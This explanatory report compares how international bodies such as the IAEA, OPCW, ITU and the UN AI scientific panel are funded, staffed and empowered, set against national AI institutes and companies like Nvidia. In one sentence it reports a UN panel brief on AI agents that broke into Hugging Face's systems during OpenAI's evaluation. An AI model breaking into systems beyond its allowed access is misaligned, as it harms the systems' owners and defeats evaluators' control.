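# Money, Staff and Authority: International Bodies Compared with States and Firms in Governing Powerful Technologies

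## How international bodies are funded, staffed and given powers

An international body is an organisation that governments set up to carry out agreed tasks, normally with its own permanent staff. Some write technical standards or safety rules. Others check whether states keep their promises, such as not turning nuclear fuel into weapons. Governments have given these bodies work on several technologies that can do great harm, including nuclear energy, industrial chemistry and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

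International bodies are small next to the states and companies they deal with. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the best known of the inspecting bodies, has a regular budget of about €442 million for 2026. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), a survey of the finances of 20 international organisations, puts large technology companies' planned spending on new AI data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars. A body with far less money can still succeed, just as a health inspector can close the kitchen of a restaurant owner who earns more. How much the gap matters depends on the body's task and on what it has besides money, such as legal authority.

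### Five bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has 180 member states. It promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology, such as power stations and cancer treatment, and runs safeguards, which are checks that states do not divert nuclear material or facilities to weapons.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, to verify that they destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. Its founders modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of security agreements.

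The United Nations Secretariat is the UN's permanent staff, led by the Secretary-General. It provides the offices and staff that newer UN bodies rely on, but it does not inspect reactors or chemical plants. Its 2026 budget largely follows a proposal to cut almost a fifth of its posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Geneva coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and develops telecommunications standards. Companies and universities can pay a fee to join alongside states. In November 2026, its member governments included AI standards in their priorities for the next four years, as CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported.

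The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the youngest of the five. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, with shorter briefs in between. A preliminary report came out in July 2026, days before the first UN dialogue on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel announced its first brief that September, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It concerned AI agents that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The panel barely counts as an international body by a strict definition, because it has no secretariat of its own. A UN office coordinates its support, with people from the ITU and from UNESCO, the UN's education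 and science agency.

### Who decides and who does the work

Most such bodies have three layers. In the IAEA, every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. A Board of Governors of 35 states directs the agency between meetings. The secretariat, made up of the Director General and staff, does the work, and the IAEA's statute puts it under the Board's control. The OPCW has the same structure under other names: a Conference of all members, an Executive Council of 41 states and a Technical Secretariat.

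Some international bodies reserve board seats for states with the most relevant technology or industry. Wasil and colleagues count 13 of the IAEA's 35 seats as reserved for states with advanced nuclear technology; the General Conference elects the other 22. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, 16 of the OPCW's 41 seats go, as a rule, to the states with the most significant chemical industry in their region. The countries with the most to inspect therefore usually sit on the board that supervises the inspectors.

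Both treaties forbid the staff to take instructions from any government, and members promise not to influence them. But governments choose who runs the secretariat. ITU members elect the secretary-general directly, and in November 2026 they re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). Governments also decide how much the secretariat may spend. The IAEA's Director General drafts a budget, the Board submits its version to the General Conference, and the Conference approves it or sends it back. The Board and the Conference each need a two-thirds majority.

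The states that vote on an international inspection body's budget are also the states it inspects, which is an odd position for an inspector. A national regulator also depends on a legislature for its money, but the firms it regulates do not have seats there.

### Where the money comes from

The steadiest income is the assessed contribution, which each member state is legally required to pay every year under an agreed formula. The scale of assessments lists each member's percentage.

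In a hypothetical body with four members and a budget of €10 million, members share the cost in proportion to national income, but none pays more than 40 per cent. Member A earns 60 per cent of the group's combined income, so the cap cuts its share by 20 percentage points. The other three cover the difference in proportion to their own incomes.

| Member | Share of combined income | Share after the ceiling | Yearly payment |
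|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | €4.00 million |
| B | 25% | 37.5% | €3.75 million |
| C | 14% | 21% | €2.10 million |
| D | 1% | 1.5% | €0.15 million |

The ceiling saves A €2 million a year and costs B €1.25 million. In return, the body depends on A for 40 per cent of its assessed income instead of 60.

The UN's real scale works in much the same way, with more adjustments. For 2025–2027 it starts from gross national income, averaged over periods of three and six years, and then gives relief for debt and low income per head. The UN Committee on Contributions' *Regular budget and working capital fund* gives a minimum share of 0.001 per cent and a maximum of 22 per cent. The OPCW also uses this scale, adjusted for differences in membership, and the IAEA's statute refers its members to the same principles. As Curl notes, the International Maritime Organization charges by the tonnage of a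 member's merchant fleet and the World Trade Organization by its share of trade, so that those who gain most from the body pay most. ITU members choose how much to pay, in units of 318,000 Swiss francs a year. The ITU's *How we are funded* gives a range from one-sixteenth of a unit to 40 units, or about 20,000 to 12.7 million francs.

Voluntary contributions are sums that a state, firm or foundation chooses to give and may stop giving. The IAEA calls such money extrabudgetary. Some donors let the body decide how to use the money, while others earmark it, which means the body may spend it only on a named purpose. Curl's concerns are that staff spend time raising funds and reporting to donors, and that a donor can use a private condition to get something it could not win in a board vote. Relying on voluntary contributions also makes planning difficult. In *The Agency's Programme and Budget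 2026–2027* (2025), the IAEA lists work for 2026 worth about two-fifths of its regular budget as "unfunded", meaning that it will go ahead if donors pay for it.

Fees are the remaining source of income. The ITU earns about a quarter of its income by recovering costs from users, such as operators that file plans for satellite networks. Fees make a body less dependent on its donors, though Curl finds that they rarely cover all costs.

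Members have a legal duty to pay assessed contributions, but no one can force a government to pay. Contributions that are due and unpaid are called arrears. If A in the example withholds its €4 million, the body has only €6 million in cash for an approved budget of €10 million. The standard penalty is loss of the vote, and it comes late. Under the UN Charter, which the United Nations' *About Finance and Budget* reproduces, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal its contributions for the preceding two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay. The IAEA and the OPCW have the same rule. A could therefore owe €7.9 million and still vote on next year's budget. Many bodies keep a cash reserve, the working capital fund, to cover such gaps, but reserves run down. In 2026 the United Nations warned its members that it had cash for its regular budget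 only until mid-August.

Governments that want to restrain an international body's budget without openly cutting it usually use one of two formulas. Zero real growth raises the budget only in line with prices. Zero nominal growth keeps the budget at the same figure, so inflation reduces what it can buy. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a body with a €10 million budget would get €10.3 million next year under zero real growth and €10 million under zero nominal growth. After ten years of zero nominal growth, its €10 million would buy what about €7.4 million bought at the start.

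A budget can grow in nominal terms while losing purchasing power. The World Health Organization's *Proposed budget 2000-2001* (1999), a paper for its board, reports that the regular budget had grown by 29 per cent in a decade. Yet over 12 years, inflation and exchange rates had together reduced its purchasing power by 21 per cent compared with zero real growth, and the organisation had cut its established regular-budget posts from 2,889 to 2,617. The IAEA's members chose similar restraint for 2026–2027, settling on zero nominal growth, 3.8 per cent a year lower than the first proposal of zero real growth.

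### Money, staff, authority and information

An international body may be weak because it lacks money, skilled staff, authority or access to information about what states and firms are actually doing. Authority here means the legal power to decide, inspect, demand information or penalise. A body can have plenty of one of these and very little of another, but people who call a body weak often do not say which it lacks.

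The Biological Weapons Convention is the most minimal case. Wasil and colleagues describe how it bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate and no formal verification process. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the convention until defectors exposed the work. A larger budget alone would not have been enough to detect the programme, because nobody had the right to inspect Soviet sites.

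The IAEA has money, trained inspectors and a right of access, but limited power to enforce its findings. It can inspect, report, withdraw its own help and suspend a member's privileges, but it must leave sanctions with real economic force to the UN Security Council. Apart from what the agency obtains through inspection and assistance agreements, its statute leaves each member to share the information that member thinks would be helpful. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and the inspections that found violations came afterwards.

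The UN panel on AI has ample expertise but little money or formal power. The resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits it to synthesising existing research without prescribing policy and gives it no power to demand documents from AI companies. The panel relies on "existing resources" and voluntary contributions, while the UN Chief Executives Board (2026) expects revenue across the UN system to fall by about 21 per cent between 2024 and 2027. The panel is independent on paper, since no UN office approves its findings.

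International bodies can use money to hire staff only within limits. The IAEA's statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention both require the permanent staff to be as small as the work allows, so these bodies are small partly by design. Their recruiters must also consider geographical spread alongside competence. Cost is a further limit for AI, because skilled people and computing power are so expensive that, in Curl's view, even groups of countries might be unable to afford some projects.

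A larger budget does not give an international body more authority. The IAEA's General Conference can raise the budget in a single session, but an amendment to the statute needs a two-thirds vote and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members, currently 120 states, each through its own constitutional process. Authority helps a body obtain information but does not guarantee it. The OPCW may request only the data it needs for its duties and must inspect in the least intrusive way possible, and even a full right of entry is of little use if no inspector can interpret what is in the building. Curl warns that people "too easily assume" more resources would make an organisation succeed, when the obstacle may be a lack of political will or a fear that secrets will leak. That warning is fair, but even with political will, a body needs resources to carry out inspections.

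### What each kind of evidence can show

Accounts and staff lists measure the gap in money and staff between international bodies and states or firms, but the figures need careful reading. In the UN Chief Executives Board's *Budgetary and financial situation of the organizations of the United Nations system* (2024), some organisations report only administrative costs as their regular budget, while others report everything they spend. The UN refugee agency's approved budget drops there from $9.2 billion for 2021 to $1.7 billion for 2022, almost certainly because the agency changed what it reported under that heading. Treaties and statutes set out what a body may do, but not how often it does it or what happens when a powerful state refuses.

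The evidence on the effect of the gap is less direct. Theories of influence explain how money might turn into control, and statistical studies test the idea across many organisations. But governments may give more money to bodies they already trust, so a link between budget and success can run in either direction. The nuclear record is more detailed and includes known failures, but it covers only one technology, which has unusual physical properties. Funding crises are the closest thing to an experiment, because the money changes while the legal powers stay the same. However, a state that stops paying has usually quarrelled with the body over something else, and the quarrel itself may do damage.

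Researchers studying corporate influence can trace who lobbied, who sat on a committee and whose wording ended up in a rule, but they cannot trace rules that nobody dared to propose. Cost estimates for an international AI body are mostly based on comparisons with the budgets of existing organisations, which Curl himself calls imperfect proxies, and they depend heavily on which tasks the estimator expects governments to hand over.

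## What budgets and staff numbers show

International bodies have much less money than the largest technology companies, but they can have more than a national AI agency. According to Curl, the United Kingdom's AI institute had a budget of £100 million in 2024. That is more than the 2026 budget of the OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons worldwide. The American institute had $10 million, about a ninth of the OPCW's budget. Curl does not say what period either sum covers, so the £100 million may be for several years. The institutes are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively.

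Companies handle much larger sums. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

### Budgets side by side

The table's dollar figures for the IAEA use a rate of about $1.096 to the euro, the rate at which Deutsch (2026) converted the OPCW's budget in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The UN figure comes from IISD, and the figures for 2024, including the pound conversion, come from Curl.

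| Group | Organisation | Year | Amount | In US dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International bodies | IAEA | 2026 | €442.1 million | $485 million | Regular budget |
| | IAEA, verification only | 2026 | €171.4 million | $188 million | Part of the regular budget |
| | IAEA, all sources | 2026 | €758.9 million | $832 million | Regular budget, aid projects and work still without funds |
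| | OPCW | 2026 | €83 million | $91 million | Annual budget |
| | UN Secretariat | 2026 | $3.45 billion | $3.45 billion | Regular budget |
| | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 2024 | $10 million | $10 million | Annual budget |
| States | UK AI institute | 2024 | £100 million | $132 million | Budget, period not given |
| | US AI institute | 2024 | $10 million | $10 million | Budget, period not given |
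| | US National AI Research Resource | 2024 | $2.6 billion over six years | $433 million a year | Estimated cost of supporting AI research outside industry |
| Firms | Nvidia | Quarter reported in November 2026 | $115.8 billion | $115.8 billion | Revenue |

The IAEA's own budget documents use a different exchange rate, one euro to one dollar. Members pay part of their contribution in each currency so that the agency does not lose money when the rate moves. Converting the 2026 regular budget to dollars at the IAEA's rate would understate it by more than $40 million.

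The planned American programme of AI research support would cost $433 million a year, nearly as much as the IAEA's entire regular budget, and it is one project of one government. The gap between international bodies and rich states therefore depends partly on what states choose to fund. The United States planned this programme while its AI institute, which tests models, had $10 million.

### One agency, several budgets

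Depending on what one counts, the IAEA's budget for 2026 is €171 million, €442 million or €759 million.

The member states approved the middle figure, which consists of €436.1 million for running costs and €6.0 million for capital investment. Verification takes 39 per cent of the running costs, and policy, management and administration take 22 per cent. The rest goes to nuclear power, medical and farming uses of nuclear techniques, safety and security, and the management of aid projects.

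The largest figure adds €129.1 million for those aid projects and €187.6 million for work that still lacks funds. It is on the same scale as the agency's recent accounts. In 2024 the IAEA had revenue of €724.1 million and expenses of €747.8 million. Assessed contributions made up about 58 per cent of the revenue.

The rest of the funding is less dependable. Voluntary cash contributions fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4 per cent, in 2024. That drop equals nearly a fifth of the 2026 regular budget for verification.

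Some IAEA programmes depend on donors far more than others, a difference that an agency-wide average hides. The regular budget covers about 77 per cent of the €223.7 million that the IAEA would like to spend on verification in 2026. Nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, gets €7.3 million from the regular budget, and another €43.0 million of planned work needs donor funding.

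The IAEA owes an estimated €409 million in future health insurance for former staff, which is almost a year's regular budget. It has set nothing aside for this and pays the costs as they fall due, from the same money that funds its current work.

### The cost of an inspection

The IAEA publishes enough about its fieldwork to allow a rough estimate of unit cost. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. These include ordinary inspections, checks that a plant matches its declared design, and visits under the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

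Dividing the 2026 regular budget for verification by the number of sites gives the first ratio:

€171.4 million ÷ 1,300 sites ≈ €132,000 per site

Dividing the same budget by the number of activities gives the second:

€171.4 million ÷ 3,000 activities ≈ €57,000 per activity

Both results are slightly too high, because the true counts are above the round numbers. The IAEA published exact figures for 2023: 1,367 sites, 3,136 activities and €162 million from the regular budget. Those give about €118,500 per site and €51,700 per activity. Adding the €28 million donors gave that year raises the results to about €139,000 and €60,600. If donors paid for everything on the 2026 list, the cost would be about €172,000 per site.

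A fair range for the IAEA's cost per site is €120,000 to €170,000 a year. Publicly traded companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial reporting, according to figures Curl cites. That is about 15 times the IAEA's cost per site at the 2026 budget. The comparison is loose because the $2.2 million is spent by the companies being checked, while the IAEA is the inspector. Its accounts leave out what nuclear plants spend on measuring and recording their material.

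The €57,000 figure covers more than sending an inspector to a reactor. The IAEA's staff spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or about four and a half days per activity. Each field day cost about €11,300 on the regular budget alone. Travel accounts for little of that, since the whole agency, including the parts that do no inspections, has €18.2 million for travel in 2026.

Much of the work happens at a desk or in a laboratory. In 2023 the IAEA acquired 1,768 satellite images, collected 1,165 samples of nuclear material and environmental dust, and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras. Staff also had to compare the results with what governments had declared. One more inspection by existing staff would probably cost much less than €57,000.

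A new kind of plant can cost much more. In Japan, builders expect to finish the main process building of a factory for mixed plutonium and uranium fuel in March 2028. The IAEA has already had to prepare for it. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), four custom-built systems for measuring the fuel were ready for shipment by mid-2025, and others were in the final stage of development. The agency also deliberately checks plutonium, highly enriched uranium and the plants that can make them more often and more intensively than other material. An average across 1,300 sites combines these plants with places that need very little attention.

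How large a budget looks can depend heavily on what it is divided by. The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It had 235,939 of them under safeguards in 2023, so the regular budget came to less than €700 for each. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because much of the material is locked in highly radioactive spent fuel, and adding fuel to a pond already monitored by camera creates little extra work.

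### How many inspectors the IAEA has

Published counts of IAEA inspectors differ. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350 in its title. An IAEA brochure from 2024 or later lists "a core group of over 275 inspectors" among almost 850 safeguards staff. The IAEA Bulletin's 2022 *Safeguards* issue gives about 275 and specifies that these were the people the agency regularly sent into the field.

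The best figure for working inspectors is therefore about 275. The word "core" suggests that other staff inspect occasionally, and a wider count could include them, but the agency's documents do not support 350 as the number of regular inspectors.

The number also depends on who counts as staff. The IAEA as a whole employs about 2,500 people (Di Sario, 2026, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*). About a third of them work in safeguards, and about a third of the safeguards staff are regular inspectors. The UN's 2026 budget abolishes 2,900 Secretariat posts, which is more than the IAEA's entire staff.

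Divided among 275 inspectors, the 2023 workload averages about five sites, 11 activities and 52 field days each. These averages understate the effort where several inspectors work on the same activity.

The number of inspectors has hardly changed since 2022, although the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards keep rising. The IAEA's capacity may still have grown, because machines have taken over some of the work. In 2023 it monitored 165 facilities through equipment that sends data back automatically. By mid-2025 it had authorised software at seven Canadian facilities that reviews surveillance images and saves inspectors a lot of time. But inspectors are still needed to negotiate entry to buildings, and the Director General's chief of cabinet told Di Sario that they now face ten-hour flights in economy class before they start work.

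### Hiring and pay

The IAEA has no general shortage of applicants. It received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy between June 2023 and June 2025, according to its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). Yet 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts were empty on 1 June 2025, up from 144 two years earlier. The agency blames the increase on budget limits, which delayed recruitment. Over those two years, 249 people left and 175 joined.

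Counting posts instead of people would overstate the agency's regular professional staff by about 17 per cent. More money would help fairly directly here, because the posts exist and people want them, though some specialists are hard to find and the agency runs separate outreach for them.

Its recruiters must consider how much each member pays, as well as competence and geographical spread, whereas a company can hire its whole research team from one country. Measured against their share of the regular budget, North America was 31 people short in 2025 and the Far East was 52 short.

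Turnover is also partly deliberate, because the IAEA has a rotation policy. Of its 1,136 regular professionals, 83 were already on a final fixed-term contract and another 277 will reach retirement age within seven years. The agency expects to lose almost a third of these staff in that time.

Replacing inspectors takes time because their introductory course lasts six months. Eleven people completed it in the year to June 2025, and another 11 had started in March. Thirty professionals in the safeguards department will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, so classes of this size are probably enough to maintain the department's size but not to increase it much.

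The IAEA has less flexibility over pay than a company does. Its *Job Description* for a nuclear safeguards inspector, a 2025 vacancy notice, places the post at P3, the middle of five professional grades. The International Civil Service Commission sets pay terms across the UN system, and its decisions helped to raise the IAEA's wage bill in 2024. An AI company can set pay person by person and add shares, but the IAEA cannot respond to a rival offer by moving one engineer to a separate pay scale.

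The budget has little room for better pay. Salaries and benefits will take €324.1 million in 2026, or 74 per cent of running costs. The Director General has set a ceiling of 75 per cent, which allows about €3 million more. In 2023 the safeguards department had €190 million from all sources for 848 people, or about €224,000 each. That money also had to cover laboratories, cameras, travel and software, so the average salary must have been well below €224,000.

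Governments fill some of the gap by paying for staff themselves. Sixteen states have agreements to send junior professional officers, and members paid for 57 such officers over the two years. The agency is also looking for donors to fund up to 20 junior technical posts in safeguards. In June 2025, its regular budget paid for 280 consultants, who do not count as staff.

### Help from outside the accounts

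Much of the IAEA's technical capacity belongs to others, so the agency does not have to build and staff all of it. The dust swabs and uranium samples that inspectors collect may go for analysis to the agency's laboratories outside Vienna or to a wider network, which includes 26 qualified laboratories run by the agency, 13 countries and the European Commission.

Twenty-three states and the European Commission run programmes to support IAEA safeguards, according to the agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). Through these programmes, the United States gave the agency a system that measures uranium in cylinders at enrichment plants without an inspector present. Germany supplied software for a new handheld radiation detector, and Australia supplied vision software for a robot that checks spent fuel in storage ponds.

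Training works in a similar way. The safeguards department ran 78 courses in the year to June 2025 and held 34 of them outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities in member states. Inspectors need to practise in a real plant, and the agency would find it hard to budget for renting a reactor even if it had the money.

A yearly budget also leaves out equipment that the IAEA bought in earlier years. At the end of June 2025, its safeguards department had about 55,600 items in use, which had cost more than €259 million. The budget also shows little of the future cost of replacing equipment. From the late 2020s, the IAEA expects that cost to exceed its past funding.

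The accounts therefore understate both what the IAEA can do and how much it relies on its members' goodwill, since a state that lends a laboratory can stop lending it. The regular budget pays for current inspections, but new abilities depend heavily on donated money, equipment and expertise. In January 2026 the safeguards department listed 17 top priorities that needed outside support, including ways to inspect small modular reactors, timely replacement of critical laboratory instruments, and the ability to keep working after a massive cyberattack.

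The department has started to look beyond governments for this support. One idea is a fund that would accept money, services and equipment from private companies as part of their corporate social responsibility work. That would ease the shortage, but an inspectorate that takes gifts from industry would need to choose its donors carefully.

National AI institutes could give an international body similar help. Curl describes a network in which they already share information without needing every member to agree. But one of the two institutes whose budgets he gives had only $10 million, so it may have few staff or little computing power to lend.

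### Nine hours of Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's revenue gives a sense of the distance between an inspectorate and a leading technology company. A 13-week quarter has 2,184 hours, counting nights and weekends:

$115.8 billion ÷ 2,184 hours ≈ $53 million per hour

$485 million ÷ $53 million per hour ≈ 9.1 hours

Nvidia therefore takes about nine hours to bring in revenue equal to the IAEA's regular budget for a year, or a little over eight hours at the IAEA's own exchange rate of one dollar to the euro. It matches the OPCW's budget in less than two hours and the UN's regular budget in under three days.

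Revenue is a poor measure of a company's power, because no company could spend all of it on contesting rules. It must first pay for production, wages, research and taxes. Companies contest rules through lobbyists, lawyers and policy staff, and through the engineers they send to committees that write standards. The cost of these people is a tiny part of revenue.

If Nvidia spent one ten-thousandth of that quarter's revenue on contesting a rule, it would spend $11.6 million, which is more than the whole budget that Curl gives for the American AI institute. The gap in revenue matters mainly because it lets a large company outspend a small agency on any single question it cares about, at a cost the company would hardly notice.

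Inspectorates have never aimed to match the spending of the industries they inspect. The IAEA can check reactors it could not afford to build because checking is usually much cheaper than building. Governments and plant operators also do much of the groundwork. The inspected state provides most of the information the IAEA uses, in the form of accounts, design details and notices of transfers. Inspectors then test that information, much as an auditor tests a bank's books. A body without a right to such records would have to find out far more for itself, so the same budget would cover much less checking.

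An organisation's task matters at least as much as its size. Curl's survey runs from the climate panel, at $10 million a year, to the International Space Station, on which member states spend $3 billion a year. That 300-fold gap does not measure their relative strength. The panel summarises research, which it can do cheaply because scientists work for it unpaid. Its budget leaves out their work, just as the IAEA's leaves out borrowed laboratories. Relying on unpaid work has limits, and climate experts have called the arrangement "intense, stressful, and unsustainable".

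Comparisons with national agencies need the same care. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, so its 2026 regular budget for verification comes to about €900,000 per state. A national institute covers one country, draws on a national treasury and may borrow staff from other parts of its government. But its budget may cover research grants and standards as well as testing, as the British institute's did in 2024. The American institute focused more narrowly on evaluating models, which accounts for some of the difference between their budgets.

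Arrears also make approved budgets misleading. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research laboratory in the United States, may be a more useful comparison than Nvidia for a body that has to understand AI systems. Curl reports that it produces cutting-edge research while spending about $30 million a year on computing, excluding salaries, which is roughly a third of the OPCW's budget. Testing and adjusting models that companies have already trained takes much less computing power than training new ones, but it requires the companies to give testers access.

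## What treaties and laws allow each side to do

Outside the European Union, no international body has a legal right to test a company's AI model. The bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical plants get their access from states that chose to join a treaty. A government can order a company on its territory to hand over documents whether or not the company agrees.

The table gives short answers to five questions about the powers of four international bodies and two regulators. The European Commission is a special case because it belongs to an organisation of 27 states but can enforce some rules against companies directly.

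| | Make binding rules? | Demand information? | Enter premises? | Impose penalties? | Act without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Only through agreements with states | Yes, from states | Yes, mostly at agreed places | Can withdraw aid and suspend membership rights | Can report a state, but cannot force entry |
| OPCW | Only within its treaty | Yes, from states | Yes, anywhere if another member asks | Can restrict membership rights | Yes in law, once a state has joined |
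| ITU | Yes, on radio use, by treaty | Only what its registration rules require | No | Can cancel unused satellite filings | Rarely |
| UN AI panel | No | No | No | No | Can publish its findings |
| European Commission, on general-purpose AI models | Yes, within the AI Act | Yes, from companies | No, but can demand access to the model | Yes, fines | Yes |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes, within limits set by Congress | Yes, from companies | Not by subpoena | Yes, mostly through orders and courts | Yes |

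### How far the IAEA's inspectors may go

The IAEA's statute allows it to apply safeguards to a country's own nuclear work "at the request of a State", so it first needs that country's consent. In practice most states have little choice, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the model text of these agreements, which remain in force as long as the state stays in the treaty.

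The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides for inspectors to have access "at all times to all places and data" that matter for safeguards. The model agreement is much narrower, limiting routine inspections to the plant's records and to "strategic points" that the agency and the state agree in advance. The state can reject individual inspectors. It normally gets a day's notice of inspections at plants with the most sensitive material and a week's notice elsewhere, although the agency may make some routine visits unannounced.

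The agreement also caps the amount of routine inspection, whatever the agency's budget. The cap depends on effective kilograms, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, while a tonne of uranium enriched to 4 per cent counts as only 1.6. A site with five effective kilograms or less gets at most one routine inspection a year. For a larger reactor, the ceiling is 50 inspector-days. For a larger plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, it is:

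30 × √E inspector-days a year

E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could receive up to 30 × √400 = 600 inspector-days a year. The ceiling for this type of plant is never below 450 inspector-days, however small E is.

In 2023 the IAEA averaged about ten and a half field days per site. Small sites lower that average, but it is no evidence that the legal limit constrains inspectors at an ordinary reactor.

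If the information from a state is inadequate, the agency may call for a special inspection, which can include places outside the routine list. It must first consult the state, and it gets the extra access only "in agreement with the State". A disagreement can go to the Board of Governors or to three arbitrators. In an urgent case the Board can call on the state to act at once, without waiting for the arbitrators, but inspectors still cannot enter by force.

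Under the model agreement, the Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. The Board does not have to prove diversion, so a state can give it a reason to make a report by keeping inspectors out. This is one of the agency's most useful powers, and it costs almost no money to use.

The additional protocol gives the agency more information and access. A state that adopts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its nuclear plans for the next ten years and even some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors who are already at a site can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any location the agency names. If the state cannot provide access there, it must make "every reasonable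 effort" to meet the agency's requirements at nearby locations or by other means. Under the model agreement, the agency needs a state's acceptance of each inspector, but under the protocol a state that does not respond within three months is considered to have accepted.

States choose whether to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025. At the end of 2024, 47 states without nuclear weapons had a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but has never brought it into force.

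Even referral to the Security Council depends on a vote. The statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds, but the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and did not refer it until September 2026. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reports that this was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. An IAEA (2026) resolution lists Iran's failure to provide requested information and access among the Board's complaints. The referral passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions (The Express Tribune, 2026). Russia and China voted against it but could not block it, whereas either can veto sanctions in the Security Council.

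### The chemical inspectors' unused power

In routine inspections, OPCW inspectors check chemical plants that states have declared. Many of these plants belong to private companies, which are not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so inspectors depend on national law for access. In the United Kingdom, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gives the energy department, DESNZ, its powers to carry out the convention. An international body that inspected AI companies would probably need a similar law in every country where it worked.

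The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Under Article IX, any member can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared ones. The OPCW's Director-General must notify that state at least 12 hours before the team arrives. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither of the two states involved may take part in that decision.

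The inspected state must give enough access to settle the question, but it can shield sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons and offer alternatives to full access. If the Council decides that the inspection request was an abuse, it can consider making the requesting state pay some of the cost.

No state has ever asked for a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The staff cannot start one themselves, because the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation", as the Director-General told the Executive Council in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). States have preferred less formal missions, including visits to Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. One likely reason is that a government that requests a challenge inspection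 is accusing another government of breaking the treaty.

The OPCW keeps its inspectors trained for a challenge inspection anyway, but many members have not made the arrangements that the convention requires. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated the points of entry that inspectors should use, 20 had not given usable information about visas, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies. The right to arrive at 12 hours' notice is less useful when inspectors have no designated point of entry.

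The Chemical Weapons Convention's penalties resemble the IAEA's. *Article XII* lets the Conference of all members act when a state ignores the Council's request to correct a problem. Possible measures include restricting the state's rights and privileges, according to *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues recount that Syria lost some of its rights after it used chemical weapons.

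### Rules without inspectors

Some of the ITU's rules are binding, although it has no power to enter buildings or fine anyone. Its Radio Regulations are a treaty, which member states revise at a conference every three or four years. A government that wants international recognition for a satellite's frequencies must file them with the ITU, and it loses the filing if nobody uses the frequencies within seven years. Operators have a strong reason to cooperate, because two satellites that interfere with each other may both become useless.

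The incentive to avoid radio interference may not carry over to AI, because a company that ignores a safety standard does not necessarily disrupt its competitors' systems. The ITU's technical standards, unlike its Radio Regulations, are also voluntary unless a government writes them into national law, so an ITU standard for AI would not be binding at first.

The UN's AI panel has even less authority, since it cannot prescribe policy or demand documents. The General Assembly's resolution requires candidates for the panel to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel can present its findings to the General Assembly up to twice a year, but governments may ignore them. Governments may also reconsider the panel's terms at a review during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

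### What governments can order companies to do

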